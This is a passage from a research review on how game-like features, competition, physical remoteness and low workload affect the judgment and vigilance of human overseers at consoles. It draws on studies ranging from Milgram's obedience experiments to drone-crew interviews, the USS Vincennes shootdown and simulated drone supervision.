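Some people played alone for 20 minutes. Others played the same grids as an earlier participant and competed against that person's recorded times. Players could not win or lose anything on a grid if the rival had already guessed it correctly, but their answer counted as usual if the rival had guessed wrongly.

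Competition led people to open about 3.7 fewer tiles before guessing (plausible range 2.4 to 5.0), and their chance of guessing correctly fell by about 7 percentage points. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes this one of the more trustworthy results in this area.

An invented example shows why hurrying made sense. One player opens 5 tiles per grid and is right 70% of the time, while another opens 13 and is right 85% of the time. If each guess wins or loses one point, the hasty player averages 0.40 points per grid and the patient one 0.70. Then a rival joins who opens 9 tiles and is right on 80% of the grids. The patient player is as accurate as before but can now score only on the 20% that the rival gets wrong, and so averages about 0.14 points per grid, assuming those grids are no harder than the others. The hasty player guesses before the rival does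 and still averages 0.40.

The people playing alone had 20 minutes to get through as many grids as they could, so they also had a reason to guess quickly. The competitors had a fixed set of grids and no time limit. The experiment therefore found that people gathered less evidence when racing another person than when racing a clock. Some competitors may also have hurried because it let them finish the session sooner.

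Tiokhin and Derex also tested whether competition makes people work harder, which might make up for the loss in accuracy. They had half the participants solve an arithmetic problem before opening each tile, so that calculating faster would let them gather evidence faster. Competitors again opened fewer tiles and were again 7 points less accurate, but there was no sign that they solved the problems faster. The planned analysis was inconclusive about whether competition affected effort, though a further analysis favoured there being no effect.

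This finding applies to races in which being second earns nothing. A console would create such a race if several reviewers shared a queue and only the first to rule on an item got credit. A table ranking reviewers by harmful actions caught would be a different kind of competition. Miranda and Palmer displayed the best score of any previous student, and Sliwinska displayed a high score from an earlier participant. Neither study found that people gave hasty, careless answers, but they didn't test the high score separately from the points.

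### From short tasks to working shifts

Reviews have not settled how these results apply to oversight. *Gamification and Cognitive Factors* notes that earlier reviews mostly covered education, motivation, theory or particular applications. It cites a meta-analysis that found a positive effect on learning, but a student can learn more from a gamified course without making more careful decisions during it. Lumsden's thesis systematically reviews gamified tests and training and reports tentatively positive results, but also poor experimental controls and designs too varied to compare easily.

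*Gamification and the Development of Metacognitive Processes*, another review, is relevant to calibration because it examines whether games help students monitor their own thinking. It finds that studies generally report a link, though its strength varies widely. Some of the studies combined the game with guided reflection and structured feedback, and did not establish which of these helped. An overseer might become better calibrated by reviewing past mistakes, even without earning points for it.

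These experiments are hard to apply to oversight, probably more because of their tasks than because several of them used students. Lumsden's online participants were 35 years old on average, and the points and the theme affected them in much the same way as they affected the younger laboratory group. In the go/no-go task, participants had to hold back on one picture in four, and in the letter search, half the displays contained a target. An overseer might see one harmful action in a hundred, and people tend to miss targets more often when they are rare. None of these experiments shows whether points would help someone stay alert for such rare cases.

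An 11-minute task also cannot show what happens over a shift. Lumsden and colleagues point out that their participants may not have had time to get bored, which would hide any benefit from making the task more interesting. Novelty could also hide the harm from a badly designed score, which people may ignore for ten minutes but learn to exploit over several months as they discover which errors it fails to count.

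Professionals also have reasons to be careful that the participants lacked. They know the system, they may have to explain a bad decision, and their mistakes can do real harm. That could make them less interested in points than a student with nothing else at stake. But the points in most of these experiments were worthless once the session ended, while a ranking at work can affect someone's pay or promotion. This gives an overseer much more reason to work out what the scoring formula rewards, so the finding that points did no harm in the go/no-go task is a poor guide to the effect of points in a control room.

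## Game-like pictures of the world and the sense of responsibility

A game-like console can affect overseers even if it gives them no score. If the people an action could harm appear as coloured markers on a map, harming them may feel less serious, and an overseer who feels less responsible may think less before approving the action. There is some evidence that distance and screens change how people feel about doing harm, but much less that this change makes them worse at judging when harm is likely.

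### The moral buffer

Cummings set out her idea of the moral buffer in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004), a paper about weapons that need a person only when their goal changes. She developed the idea in her 2006 article on accountability.

Cummings starts with physical distance, since an operator can launch a missile from more than 1,000 miles away and never face the consequences. The operator knows that people will suffer but sees few signs of it on the screen, so the knowledge stirs little emotion. People then start to shift some of the blame to the computer. When a system acts by itself and gives little feedback, they tend to treat it as an agent with a will of its own, and airline pilots ask about their flight computers, "Why did it do that?" Cummings also cites interviews in which 29 computer science students, who presumably understood computers better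 than most people, held them at least partly responsible for errors.

An operator who feels far from the harm and shares the blame with a machine has less reason to treat the decision as their own. Cummings fears that such an operator will deliberate less. Older missiles required months of planning before launch, but a commander can redirect newer ones in flight within minutes.

Not all of the steps have to be present. Cummings's medical example is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant for doctors to consult it, but a busy doctor could come to treat its estimate as the decision and feel that the computer had turned off the life support. Physical distance does little to explain this, since the patient is in the same building.

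Her example of a game-like feature is a cheerful cartoon dog that serves as the help function in a military tool for planning missile strikes. She argues that the dog could make planners feel more detached from the deaths they are planning. She considers the defence that a friendly interface relieves stress, but replies that making the task more "fun" is the wrong way to relieve it.

Cummings did not test the effect of the dog. She argues from analogy, and the analogy is loose. The dog does not move the planner further from the target, hide any information or recommend a strike. It could affect the planner only by changing the mood of the task, and most of her evidence is about distance and automation. In the go/no-go experiment, people shot more civilians with the cowboy theme, but its figures were also harder to tell apart, so the result is weak evidence that mood matters.

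A moral buffer differs from moral disengagement, a concept from the psychologist Albert Bandura. People who disengage morally switch off their own disapproval to do something they would otherwise condemn, for example by using euphemisms or passing responsibility to someone else. A moral buffer is a property of the interface or procedure. It can make disengagement easier, but it can also affect a conscientious overseer who has nothing to excuse. If Cummings is right, telling that overseer to take the job seriously would not remove the buffer.

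### Milgram's distances

Much of the evidence on distance comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give another person, the "learner", increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. Cummings writes that 70% of participants refused when the learner was in sight, and 35% refused when the learner was out of sight and contact.

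Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) went back to Milgram's data sheets in *Meta-Milgram* and reported the counts for each condition. Refusing here means stopping before the maximum of 450 volts.

| Position of the learner | Went to 450 volts | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Next room, no cries | 26 of 40 | 35% |
| Next room, cries audible | 25 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Same room | 16 of 40 | 60% |
| Same room, with the participant holding the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 70% |

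Cummings's 70% refusal rate comes from the condition in which participants had to hold the learner's hand in place. When the learner was only in the same room, 60% refused, so the gap relevant to her argument is 25 percentage points, not 35. With 40 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 46 points.

Adding detail to the display may not fix a moral buffer. In the second row, participants who heard cries through the wall had far more evidence of suffering than those who heard none, yet only one more of them refused.

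Comparing the rows is risky, though. The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb, who wanted to vary the distances within a single experiment, points out in Medical Xpress (2024) that Milgram ran his conditions at different times and compared them afterwards. Haslam and colleagues add that the experimenter often departed from the script and that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up. They pooled 21 conditions, with 740 people, and found that closeness to the learner still predicted refusal after they allowed for the other differences they had coded. This supports the direction of the effect but doesn't fix problems in how Milgram collected the data.

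Two of the less famous conditions are closer to an overseer's job. In one, participants chose the shock level themselves while the learner cried out in the next room as usual, and only 1 of 40 went to the maximum. The distance was the same as in the second row, so distance without orders produced very little cruelty. This result fits poorly with Cummings's argument, because Cummings describes the users of weapon consoles as decision makers with authority rather than subordinates following orders.

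In the other condition, which supports her argument, participants only read out the memory test while someone else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. An overseer who approves an action that a machine then carries out has more control than those participants did, but is also one step removed from the act. On this evidence, having someone or something else carry out the action may matter at least as much as what the screen looks like.

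### Grossman and the soldiers who did not fire

Cummings also relies on Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer and writer on the psychology of killing. Grossman argues that people strongly resist killing, most of all in hand-to-hand combat and less as the target gets further away. He says that screens and thermal sights also create emotional distance, which he calls "Nintendo warfare", and reports virtually no refusals to fire from long range.

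Much of his case for a natural resistance relies on S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian who claimed that only a small minority of soldiers in the Second World War fired their weapons in combat. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, reports the claimed share as no more than 15–20% and argues from Canadian experience that it is premature to apply it beyond the soldiers Marshall studied. Even a defender of Marshall, writing in American Heritage, concedes that Marshall did not gather the figures scientifically or ask soldiers in his interviews how many had fired.

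If Marshall was wrong, soldiers might still find it easier to kill from further away. But his figure would not show this even if it were correct, because it describes how many riflemen fired and does not compare them with more distant killers such as bomber crews. Grossman's graph of resistance against distance is therefore best treated as a hypothesis.

### Killing ladybugs by video link

Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tested the effect of remoteness directly in 2017. They showed students a fake machine that appeared to grind up ladybugs but killed none. They chose ladybugs because people like them. Each student had ten ladybugs, had to kill at least two "so that we have a good test", and could kill as many more as they liked.

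According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, the 317 students either sat two feet from the machine or operated it from another room, watching and listening over a video link. Those in another room killed more. Whether the researchers said the machine was nearby or across the country made no significant difference, which surprised Rutchick, he told CSUN Today in *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017). The result suggests that operating the machine through a screen matters more than how many miles away it is.

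The result is less secure than it first looked. In *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), including Rutchick, repeated the experiment with 205 students. Remote students killed an average of 4.96 ladybugs beyond the required two, compared with 4.37 for those beside the machine, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The remote students did feel less bad about it, scoring 5.06 on a nine-point scale of negative feeling, compared with 5.91. The 2017 experiment had found the reverse, a significant difference in killing but not in feeling.

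The results of both experiments point in the same direction on both measures, so remoteness may well have a small effect on killing that the second experiment had too few participants to detect. Katz and colleagues chose a sample size that gave them a good chance of finding an effect about twice as large as the one they observed.

They also asked what about the remote set-up changed people's feelings. Remote students felt further from the machine and the insects, but they did not rate the task as significantly less vivid or real. If that holds for consoles, an overseer could have a sharp, realistic picture and still feel far away.

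Students who felt less bad killed more ladybugs, as the moral buffer argument predicts. But they reported their feelings afterwards, and someone who has just killed ten ladybugs has a reason to decide it was not so bad. Katz and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the milder feelings came before the killing or after it.

Other research also suggests that physical distance may matter less than the factors that usually accompany it. Nagel and Waldmann, in *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, ran five experiments on people's sense of duty to help strangers. They found no effect of distance itself once they separated it from factors such as how directly people learn of the need. But feeling physically close to someone may still matter. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas*, describes research in which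 people were less willing to sacrifice someone for the greater good when that person felt physically closer.

Experiments with blurred faces come closest to testing the effect of the picture itself, because blurring changes how a person looks without moving them further away. Participants played the Dictator Game, in which one person decides how to split money with another. Nautilus reports that people kept more for themselves when the other player's face was blurred. In one of the three experiments, the players were on a live video call. A map icon removes more of a person than a blur does, so it could plausibly have a larger effect, but the experiments didn't test icons.

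These results don't show that people judge badly when they act remotely. A student who killed eight ladybugs made no mistake, because the instructions allowed it, and there is no correct way to split the money. To show a loss of care, the experiments would have needed ladybugs that participants should spare and evidence about which ones those were.

### The "PlayStation mentality"

In 2010 Philip Alston, the United Nations investigator on extrajudicial executions, warned that killings ordered far from the battlefield could lead to a "Playstation" mentality. Stabroek News (2010) carried the Reuters story, which also reported his call for a halt to CIA-directed drone strikes. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Alston, 2010) dealt chiefly with the legal issues raised by targeted killing. The Dutch scholars Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van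 Est made a fuller psychological argument about the "cubicle warrior", their term for someone who fights from behind a screen. They contended that the system conditions this person to dehumanise the enemy.

Joseph Campo, a US Air Force officer who had flown MQ-1 and MQ-9 drones, interviewed 111 drone pilots and sensor operators from 13 squadrons, all of whom had killed people remotely. None of them thought the work was like playing video games. More than a fifth reported both positive and negative emotions about the same event. About 4% had opted out of a strike to avoid killing, and half of those had tried to hide it from their superiors.

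Four per cent of 111 is only four or five people, but the figure matters for Grossman's claim that almost nobody refuses to fire from a distance. If some people refuse secretly, the lack of recorded refusals is only weak evidence for that claim.

British crews describe a more open kind of refusal. *Drone crews and moral engagement* (Lee, 2017), a reply to an article by Bandura, draws on interviews with 72 people in the British Reaper drone community and on strikes Lee watched as they happened. The crews worked under a policy of causing no civilian casualties, and Lee reports that they regularly refused shots that might kill civilians. Sometimes this meant watching enemy fire continue to hit friendly soldiers on the ground. One pilot told Lee about spending weeks watching a man who played with his children, then seeing the family's grief after the strike.

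Lee believes that high-definition video draws crews further into what they see. Campo, who could compare crews with different equipment and experience, found that high-definition video had no effect on their reactions to killing and that tracking a target for a long time made little difference. Lee's observations were preliminary, and the stories behind them may be true but not typical. Campo measured reactions to killing, not how absorbed crews were while watching. It is therefore unclear whether a more lifelike picture would make an overseer feel more responsible.

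*A Playstation Mentality to Killing?* (Molenkamp, Weerdesteijn and Smeulers, 2025) is a third source, smaller and less direct. Its 11 respondents included scholars, a therapist and military personnel from the United States, the Netherlands and Israel, selected for their insight into drone pilots' working environment. They suggested that pilots do suffer mental health problems from the work, and that colleagues are more likely to stigmatise these problems because the pilots are far from the battlefield. They also described differences between countries and units. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, though it can show that they exist.

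All these accounts depend on what people are willing to tell an interviewer. Crews know that outsiders accuse them of treating war as a game, and they have good reason to deny it, especially to a fellow officer. The stigma that Molenkamp and colleagues describe could create the opposite bias by leading crews to hide their distress. The interviews may also miss people who left the service because the work was unbearable, or who felt nothing and saw no point in discussing it.

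The wording of the question probably matters too. In *Drones and Video Games*, Grayson (2014) quotes the memoir of Matthew Martin, a Predator drone pilot, who found one engagement "almost like playing the computer game Civilization", a strategy game, "except with real consequences". Martin could honestly have told Campo that the job was not analogous to a game and still said yes to someone who asked whether it ever felt like one.

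Grayson argues that critics misunderstand games as well as drones. Players become attached to characters and places, so an interface that resembles a game does not necessarily make its user indifferent. He also cites the historian Joanna Bourke, who found that soldiers often felt an emotional connection to their enemies and killed them anyway. If Bourke is right, a strong sense of the enemy's humanity does not guarantee restraint.

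The crews' distress is also a poor measure of their care because some of it followed things going wrong. Campo found the strongest reactions after events in which friendly troops were in danger or a strike harmed, or nearly harmed, people or property it should have spared. A crew that made more mistakes might well report more distress.

How much psychological harm drone operators appear to suffer also depends on whom they are compared with. Grayson writes that drone operators have higher rates of post-traumatic stress disorder than other pilots, while Katz and colleagues cite research finding fewer symptoms among drone operators than among combat soldiers. These claims are compatible, and together they are evidence against the idea that crews feel nothing, though they don't rule out that distance softens what crews feel.

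### What the *Vincennes* crew could not see

Grayson thinks the real danger is operators' faith that they can see everything they need to see at the decisive moment. A picture can mislead people who are far from detached, as it did when the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time, and its consoles had no game elements.

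According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's sensor data were accurate, and the captain, Will Rogers, received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. A crew member then began reporting that it was descending. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, when the airliner was above 13,000 feet.

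Cummings blames the display because the crew had to work out changes in altitude themselves. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* that the large screens Rogers was probably watching did not show speed or altitude.

*The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), offers a different explanation. The ship's computer gave every aircraft a track number, and the airliner began as 4474. The computer then switched the airliner to 4131, the number another ship was using for it, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending far away over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, the crew told him that it was descending, which was true of the jet but not of the airliner.

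The two explanations imply different fixes. If the crew miscalculated, an arrow showing whether each aircraft was climbing or descending would have helped. If they looked up the wrong number, the arrow beside it would have pointed down and reinforced their mistake. In that case, they needed a warning that the number had been reassigned to another aircraft. People supervising any system that shows many units on a map could face the same problem whenever the software renames or reuses an icon.

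It is also uncertain how much the altitude report mattered. In an endorsement attached to the investigation, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it had settled the decision. The aircraft had taken off from an airfield that the military also used, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered its warnings, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. The chairman was defending the Navy's conduct, so he had some reason to play down the crew's errors, but these other pressures were real. He still recommended testing an "ascending" or "descending" label on the large screen, and the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Secretary of Defense promised changes to the displays.

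Cox recounts that the commander of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, although his ship had a less advanced radar than the *Vincennes*. The commander saw the aircraft climbing steadily and detected none of the emissions he would expect from a fighter. He kept his conclusion to himself because he assumed that the *Vincennes* had a better picture.

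### Feeling responsible and deciding correctly

Rogers had plenty of responsibility. He had to protect his crew and believed that an attack was coming, which gave him a reason to fire on fairly weak evidence. The British Reaper crews had a reason to hold fire on fairly weak evidence because they felt responsible for civilians on the ground.

Two captains could feel equally responsible and be equally good at telling airliners from fighters, but make opposite decisions about the same blip because they weigh the possible mistakes differently. Suppose one captain considers losing the ship ten times as bad as shooting down an innocent aircraft. To minimise the expected loss, he should fire at anything with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being hostile, or about 9%. If the other captain considers the two outcomes equally bad, he should wait until the chance exceeds 50%.

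In signal detection terms, a sense of responsibility can shift the overseer's criterion in either direction, but it improves sensitivity only if it leads the overseer to find better evidence. This can happen when there is time and the evidence is available, which may explain why people who had to justify their decisions did better in the flight-simulation study that Cummings cites. A sense of responsibility cannot make up for a fact that the display omits if the overseer does not know that anything is missing.

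People can also become more accurate while feeling less responsible, as did participants left with a single option in the delivery-drone experiment by Faas and colleagues. Using a questionnaire about responsibility to rank the groups by accuracy would have put them in the wrong order.

Refused shots are similarly weak evidence of good judgment, although they are at least decisions and not feelings. Some of the shots Reaper crews refused would presumably have killed civilians, and others would have saved soldiers without harming anyone else. A crew that refused every shot would never kill a civilian, but it would also leave every soldier under fire. Lee's account does not report how many refusals were good and how many were needless.

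The effect of Cummings's cartoon dog would be easier to assess. Researchers could give two groups of planners the same tool, one with the dog and one without, plant errors in the plans, count how many each group found, and ask the planners how responsible they felt.

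## Game-style consoles and video game players in military simulators

Military laboratories have the simulators to run this kind of comparison, but they have mostly used them to study how one person could manage many drones and who would be good at the job. Most of their results bear only indirectly on game-like consoles.

### What drone designers looked for in games

*Capability and Interface Assessment of Gaming Technologies* (Gacy, 2011) examined games for the Air Force Research Laboratory. At the time, an operator could control at most one drone, and some larger systems needed several people per aircraft. The Air Force wanted one person to control several drones at once, which meant that the operator would not be attending to most of them at any given moment.

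Players of real-time strategy games face the same shortage of attention. They give a unit an order, let the software handle the details and move on to the next unit. Game companies spend years and millions of dollars making this work for experienced customers who have many other games to choose from. Gacy reasoned that it made economic sense to learn from their designs, and studied games by playing them, looking at screenshots and reading reviews.

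| Game | Feature | What Gacy drew from it for drones |
|---|---|---|
| *Supreme Commander* | Smooth zoom from one vehicle to the whole theatre of war, with planned routes shown on request | Gives an overview without clutter, but someone taking over a mission may also need to know the purpose of each route |
| *Mech Commander* | Status bars attached to units | Easy to read in a game, but confusing on a live map if the labels are slightly out of place |
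| *StarCraft* | Spoken confirmation of each selection and order | Operators also need to know when a unit has finished its task or strayed from it |
| *Tetris* | A preview of the next piece | After an error, the console could show more of what is coming until the operator recovers |
| *World of Warcraft*, with an add-on | Coloured squares that flag teammates in trouble and prepare a remedy | The operator only has to authorise the response |

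Some of these features could affect judgment as well as speed. With the coloured squares, the software has already chosen a response. Gacy notes that a designer could go slightly further and have the software act by default after a set time, so that the operator would veto responses instead of approving them. Gacy warns that small changes like this can add up over many decisions and many aircraft.

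*StarCraft*'s spoken confirmations also identify only the type of unit, a weakness that matters more with drones. An operator with six identical aircraft could send the wrong one and hear the same confirmation. The *Vincennes* crew may have made a similar mistake with a reassigned track number.

Gacy also looked at *Raven Squad*, in which the player can command a whole squad or switch to one soldier's view. Players tend to feel more in control in the soldier's view. A drone operator might likewise focus on one aircraft and feel in command while losing track of the others.

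Gacy thought *Strategic Conquest*, an old turn-based game rather than an RTS game, might best represent the supervision of several drones. Nothing in it moves until the player has finished planning, so quick reactions don't matter.

Gacy found the survey less directly useful than hoped. Games have to be enjoyable, so their designers keep players busy even when this makes the players worse at the mission. But a drone operator may have nothing to do for an hour because everything is going well. Gacy was looking for ideas and did not test any of them on operators.

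### Finding the right icon

One experiment tested a panel inspired by games in which players choose from a large set of icons. Each icon stood for a "play", a routine that the operator delegates to highly autonomous vehicles. The researchers arranged the icons in rows by type of play, by type of vehicle or at random, and coloured them by play, by vehicle or not at all. Participants had to find and select the play they were told to call.

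People were quickest with rows arranged by vehicle, and they also rated that layout more highly. Colour made no difference. Arranging the rows by vehicle could give operators more time to decide whether to press a button, because they would spend less time looking for it.

The researchers chose every command, so the experiment could show how quickly participants found a play but not whether they would have called a foolish one. It also did not compare the game-inspired panel with a plain one, since all the layouts were versions of the same panel.

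### Are gamers less overconfident?

Other researchers have kept the console the same and compared the people using it. *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions* (Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues, 2017) had 60 people supervise a simulated cargo flight from Liverpool to Blackpool. They were 15 video game players, 15 private pilots, 15 professional pilots and 15 people with no experience of gaming or flying.

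The flight was a 33-minute video that stopped 21 times for a decision, seven times at each of three levels of danger. Participants had 45 seconds to choose one of three options, which always included leaving the automation in control and taking over manually. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Two expert drone pilots had verified the best option for each decision.

The averages that Wheatcroft and colleagues report, converted here to percentages and to confidence per decision, do not support their conclusion that gamers were the least overconfident group.

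| Group | Correct, all decisions | Confidence, all decisions | Correct, high danger | Confidence, high danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaming or flying | 64% | 7.0 | 59% | 6.7 |
| Gamers | 70% | 8.2 | 59% | 7.8 |
| Private pilots | 72% | 7.6 | 62% | 7.3 |
| Professional pilots | 75% | 8.6 | 67% | 8.2 |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Gamers were significantly more confident than people with no experience, by about 0.9 standard deviations. They were also about 0.4 standard deviations more accurate, but that difference could easily be due to chance. On the most dangerous decisions, the two groups were equally accurate, but the gamers were still more confident.

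If a rating of 7.8 means 78% sure, gamers overestimated their accuracy on those decisions by about 19 percentage points, professional pilots by 15, private pilots by 11 and the inexperienced group by 8. These gaps are rough because a rating out of ten is not really a probability, but the gamers' gap was the largest.

Wheatcroft and colleagues based their conclusion on a different measure, the correlation between each person's confidence and accuracy. Gamers had the highest average correlation on the most dangerous decisions (0.27, compared with −0.10 to 0.09 for the other groups) but the lowest on the least dangerous ones (0.21, compared with 0.34 to 0.57). Neither the overall difference between groups nor the change in those differences across danger levels was statistically significant.

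This correlation also doesn't measure overconfidence. Someone who rates their confidence as 10 for every correct answer and 9 for every wrong one has a perfect correlation but is badly overconfident about the wrong answers. A high correlation would still be valuable in an overseer.

The article also reports that all groups were more confident when they left the automation in control than when they took over, which would be a sign of automation bias. This appears to be an error, because the researchers compared total rather than average confidence, and the totals fit five automated decisions and two manual ones at each danger level. Dividing by those numbers gives an average confidence of 7.8 for automated decisions and 8.6 for manual ones at low danger, and 7.5 and 7.4 at high danger.

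### Gamers under load

In *Video Game Experience And Gender As Predictors Of Performance And Stress*, Lin, Wohleber and colleagues (2015) had 101 people supervise several simulated drones for an hour. The participants analysed images and authorised the release of weapons, with help from automation. The researchers varied the workload and how much the automation did by itself.

People with more gaming expertise did better on a demanding part of the surveillance work, and they felt more engaged and less distressed. With 101 people, a correlation of about 0.2 is statistically significant, but it would mean gaming expertise accounted for only 4% of the variation in performance. Unless the correlation is much stronger than that, gaming expertise is a poor basis for picking individual operators.

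Gamers also trusted the automation more when the work was demanding. Whether that is good depends on how often the automation is wrong. A busy operator who accepts everything from an aid that is wrong 2% of the time may be using limited attention sensibly, but doing the same with an aid that is wrong 30% of the time would be dangerous.

In a later experiment, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2016) found that people with more gaming expertise relied less on an aid with low reliability. This is some evidence that gamers are good at judging when to trust an aid, which would fit with the earlier result. Checking this would require an experiment that varied both workload and reliability for the same people.

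It is also unclear how much of the gamers' advantage comes from playing games. Schuster, Fincannon and colleagues found that spatial ability helped explain the link between gaming and route planning among operators of ground vehicles, but not among operators of aircraft. Games may improve spatial ability, or people with good spatial ability may enjoy games more. The effects of sex and age can also be confused with those of gaming. *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (Lin, 2017) found that differences between men and women in stress and performance were no longer significant once the analysis accounted for gaming experience. Wheatcroft's gamers were 22 years old on average, compared with 46 for the professional pilots.

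Comparing gamers with other people cannot show whether a game-like console is a good idea, even if the two groups are perfectly matched. Suppose gamers catch 85% of harmful actions on a plain console and 70% on a game-like one, while other people catch 75% and 60%. A study that used only the game-like console would show that gamers catch 10 percentage points more than other people, but not that the console makes both groups miss another 15% of harmful actions. These studies can help an air force decide whom to recruit, but a designer needs a comparison between consoles.

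### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Gamers may also perform well when they are busy but poorly when little is happening. In an MIT master's thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) tested people on a four-hour watch. Each person supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and only one target appeared per hour. The software prompted the operator to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

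Participants sat three to a room with phones, magazines, snacks and the internet, while a camera recorded them. Hart tested 39 people and had complete data for 30. On average, they spent 34% of the time focused on the console, 22% watching it while doing something else and 44% distracted. They spent most of their distracted time reading, texting, browsing and doing similar activities. Focused attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

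*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013), the published version of the study, adds that reaction times to the system's prompts also generally fell over the session, so people were responding faster while paying less attention.

The mission required participants to use the console for only 1.9% of the time, or about four and a half minutes. They used it for 11.4%, or 27 minutes, mostly to review plans and order searches that nobody had asked for. The total was about the same regardless of how often the software prompted them.

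This extra activity had mixed results. People who worked with the console more found targets and destroyed hostile ones sooner, though partly because finding a target creates work. They were worse at tracking targets, apparently because they interrupted software that was working well on its own. Each additional percentage point of time spent working with the console was associated with a drop of about 0.6 percentage points in tracking. More active people also answered questions about the state of the mission less accurately (a correlation of −0.50). A console that awarded points for activity could encourage these interruptions.

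Ten of the 30 participants played video games at least weekly. They scored about half a point worse at destroying hostile targets, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combined speed with the number destroyed, after Hart allowed for how much people worked with the console. Hart suggests this is because gamers are used to constant stimulation. That is plausible and would fit gamers' better results in Lin's busier simulation, but Hart did not test the explanation, and ten people is a very small sample. Two of the eight best performers were gamers, which is about what chance would produce.

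### Did distraction help?

The woman with the best score focused on the console for 75% of the session. The man who came second was distracted for 37% of it. He spent about two hours in a political argument with another participant, but turned back to his console roughly 42 times an hour. Two others among the top eight were distracted about 70% of the time.

Across all participants in the experiment covered by MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, those who focused more tended to perform better, with a correlation of 0.37 that fell just short of statistical significance. The group that did best at destroying hostile targets was distracted 41% of the time, and the worst group 56%. The article reported that operators were less bored and performed better with a little distraction, but the experiment does not show this, because the researchers did not assign some people to be distracted and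 others to concentrate.

A safer conclusion is that some people can do well while distracted if they check the console often enough. Whether they can may depend on how long a threat lasts. Hart's targets stayed on the map, so an operator lost little by looking up only every minute or two. The same operator would miss most requests on a console that allowed ten seconds to veto each one.

The study also provides little evidence about how well operators can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Colour-coded symbols showed which targets were hostile, so operators mainly had to find them and authorise the shot. The performance scores did not penalise false alarms. More than a third of the participants destroyed all of the hostile targets in four hours, while five destroyed none.

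### Would a game keep operators awake?

The mission in Hart's study was already quite like a game, so the results are not clear evidence that it should have been more like one. The consent form called the console "video game-like", the researchers scored people on the targets they found and destroyed, and the best performer won a $250 gift card on top of the $125 that everyone received. Participants were still distracted for almost half the time. They might have been even more distracted without the score and the prize, but the study had no version without them for comparison.

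Hart recommended letting the automation hand over more tasks when the operator has too little to do. In the MIT News article, Cummings suggests that occasional busywork or distraction might help, and describes plans to test periodic alerts. Real tasks seem preferable to invented ones, since tracking got worse when people made work for themselves.

Researchers also disagree about why attention fades on a long watch. According to Wohleber's *Vigilance and Automation* (2019), Peter Hancock blames the dull displays typical of laboratory tasks, which bore people and take away their sense of control. Joel Warm and colleagues argue that automation turns an active job into monitoring, so attention is likely to fade however good the display is. A more interesting console could solve much of the problem if Hancock is right, but on Warm's account it would help only if it gave the operator more of the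 actual work.

According to Lin's review of earlier research, game elements may make people feel more engaged in complex tasks, and engagement typically has a correlation of about 0.3 with performance on tasks that need attention. This modestly supports the idea that game elements can help. Even if a game-like console raised engagement by a full standard deviation, which would be a large effect, and engagement directly caused better performance, the expected gain in performance would be only about 0.3 standard deviations.

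In another four-hour drone simulation, performance began to decline after 15 minutes, and researchers found insufficient evidence that two other remedies, a secondary task and changes to the lighting, helped. None of these studies compared long watches with and without game elements, so the effect of those elements on misses remains unknown.

Such an experiment would take many hours of watching because the events are rare. Suppose operators catch 70% of events on a plain console and 85% on a game-like one. Researchers would need about 120 events in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. At one event per hour, that means 30 people in each group doing four-hour watches, or 240 hours in total. They would need more people if some missed most events and others missed hardly any. Making events more frequent would reduce the hours needed, but it would also make the watch less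 boring.

### Directing attention without a score

A console can also direct users' attention without rewarding them for it. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested a system that tracks a commander's gaze and points out changes the commander seems to have missed. Each of the 25 participants, mostly students with military training, protected a simulated convoy with three drones and their computer-controlled operators while watching three large screens and a tabletop display.

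When something critical happened, such as the loss of a drone, the system checked whether the commander looked at the relevant area within three seconds. If not, it displayed a message, changed the colour of a status light or flashed a red box. Commanders who were already looking there saw no cue, which kept the screen from filling with alerts.

Everyone did one mission with the cues and one without. Half the mission score depended on the health of the convoy, 35% on the time taken and 15% on reporting late air strikes. People scored significantly higher with the cues overall, but the gain appeared only among those who did the mission without cues first. Those who started with the cues scored about the same both times.

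Practice alone doesn't explain this result, because it would also have improved the second scores of the group that started with the cues. Cues and practice together could produce the pattern Jei and colleagues found. If each adds 8 points, people who get the cues second gain 16 points on their second attempt, while people who get them first score the same both times, because they lose 8 points without the cues and gain 8 from practice.

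It is also possible that the cues help only people who already know the task, or that people who started with the cues learned where to look and kept doing so afterwards. Jei and colleagues recommend an experiment in which each person uses only one version, so that experience with one version can't affect performance on the other.

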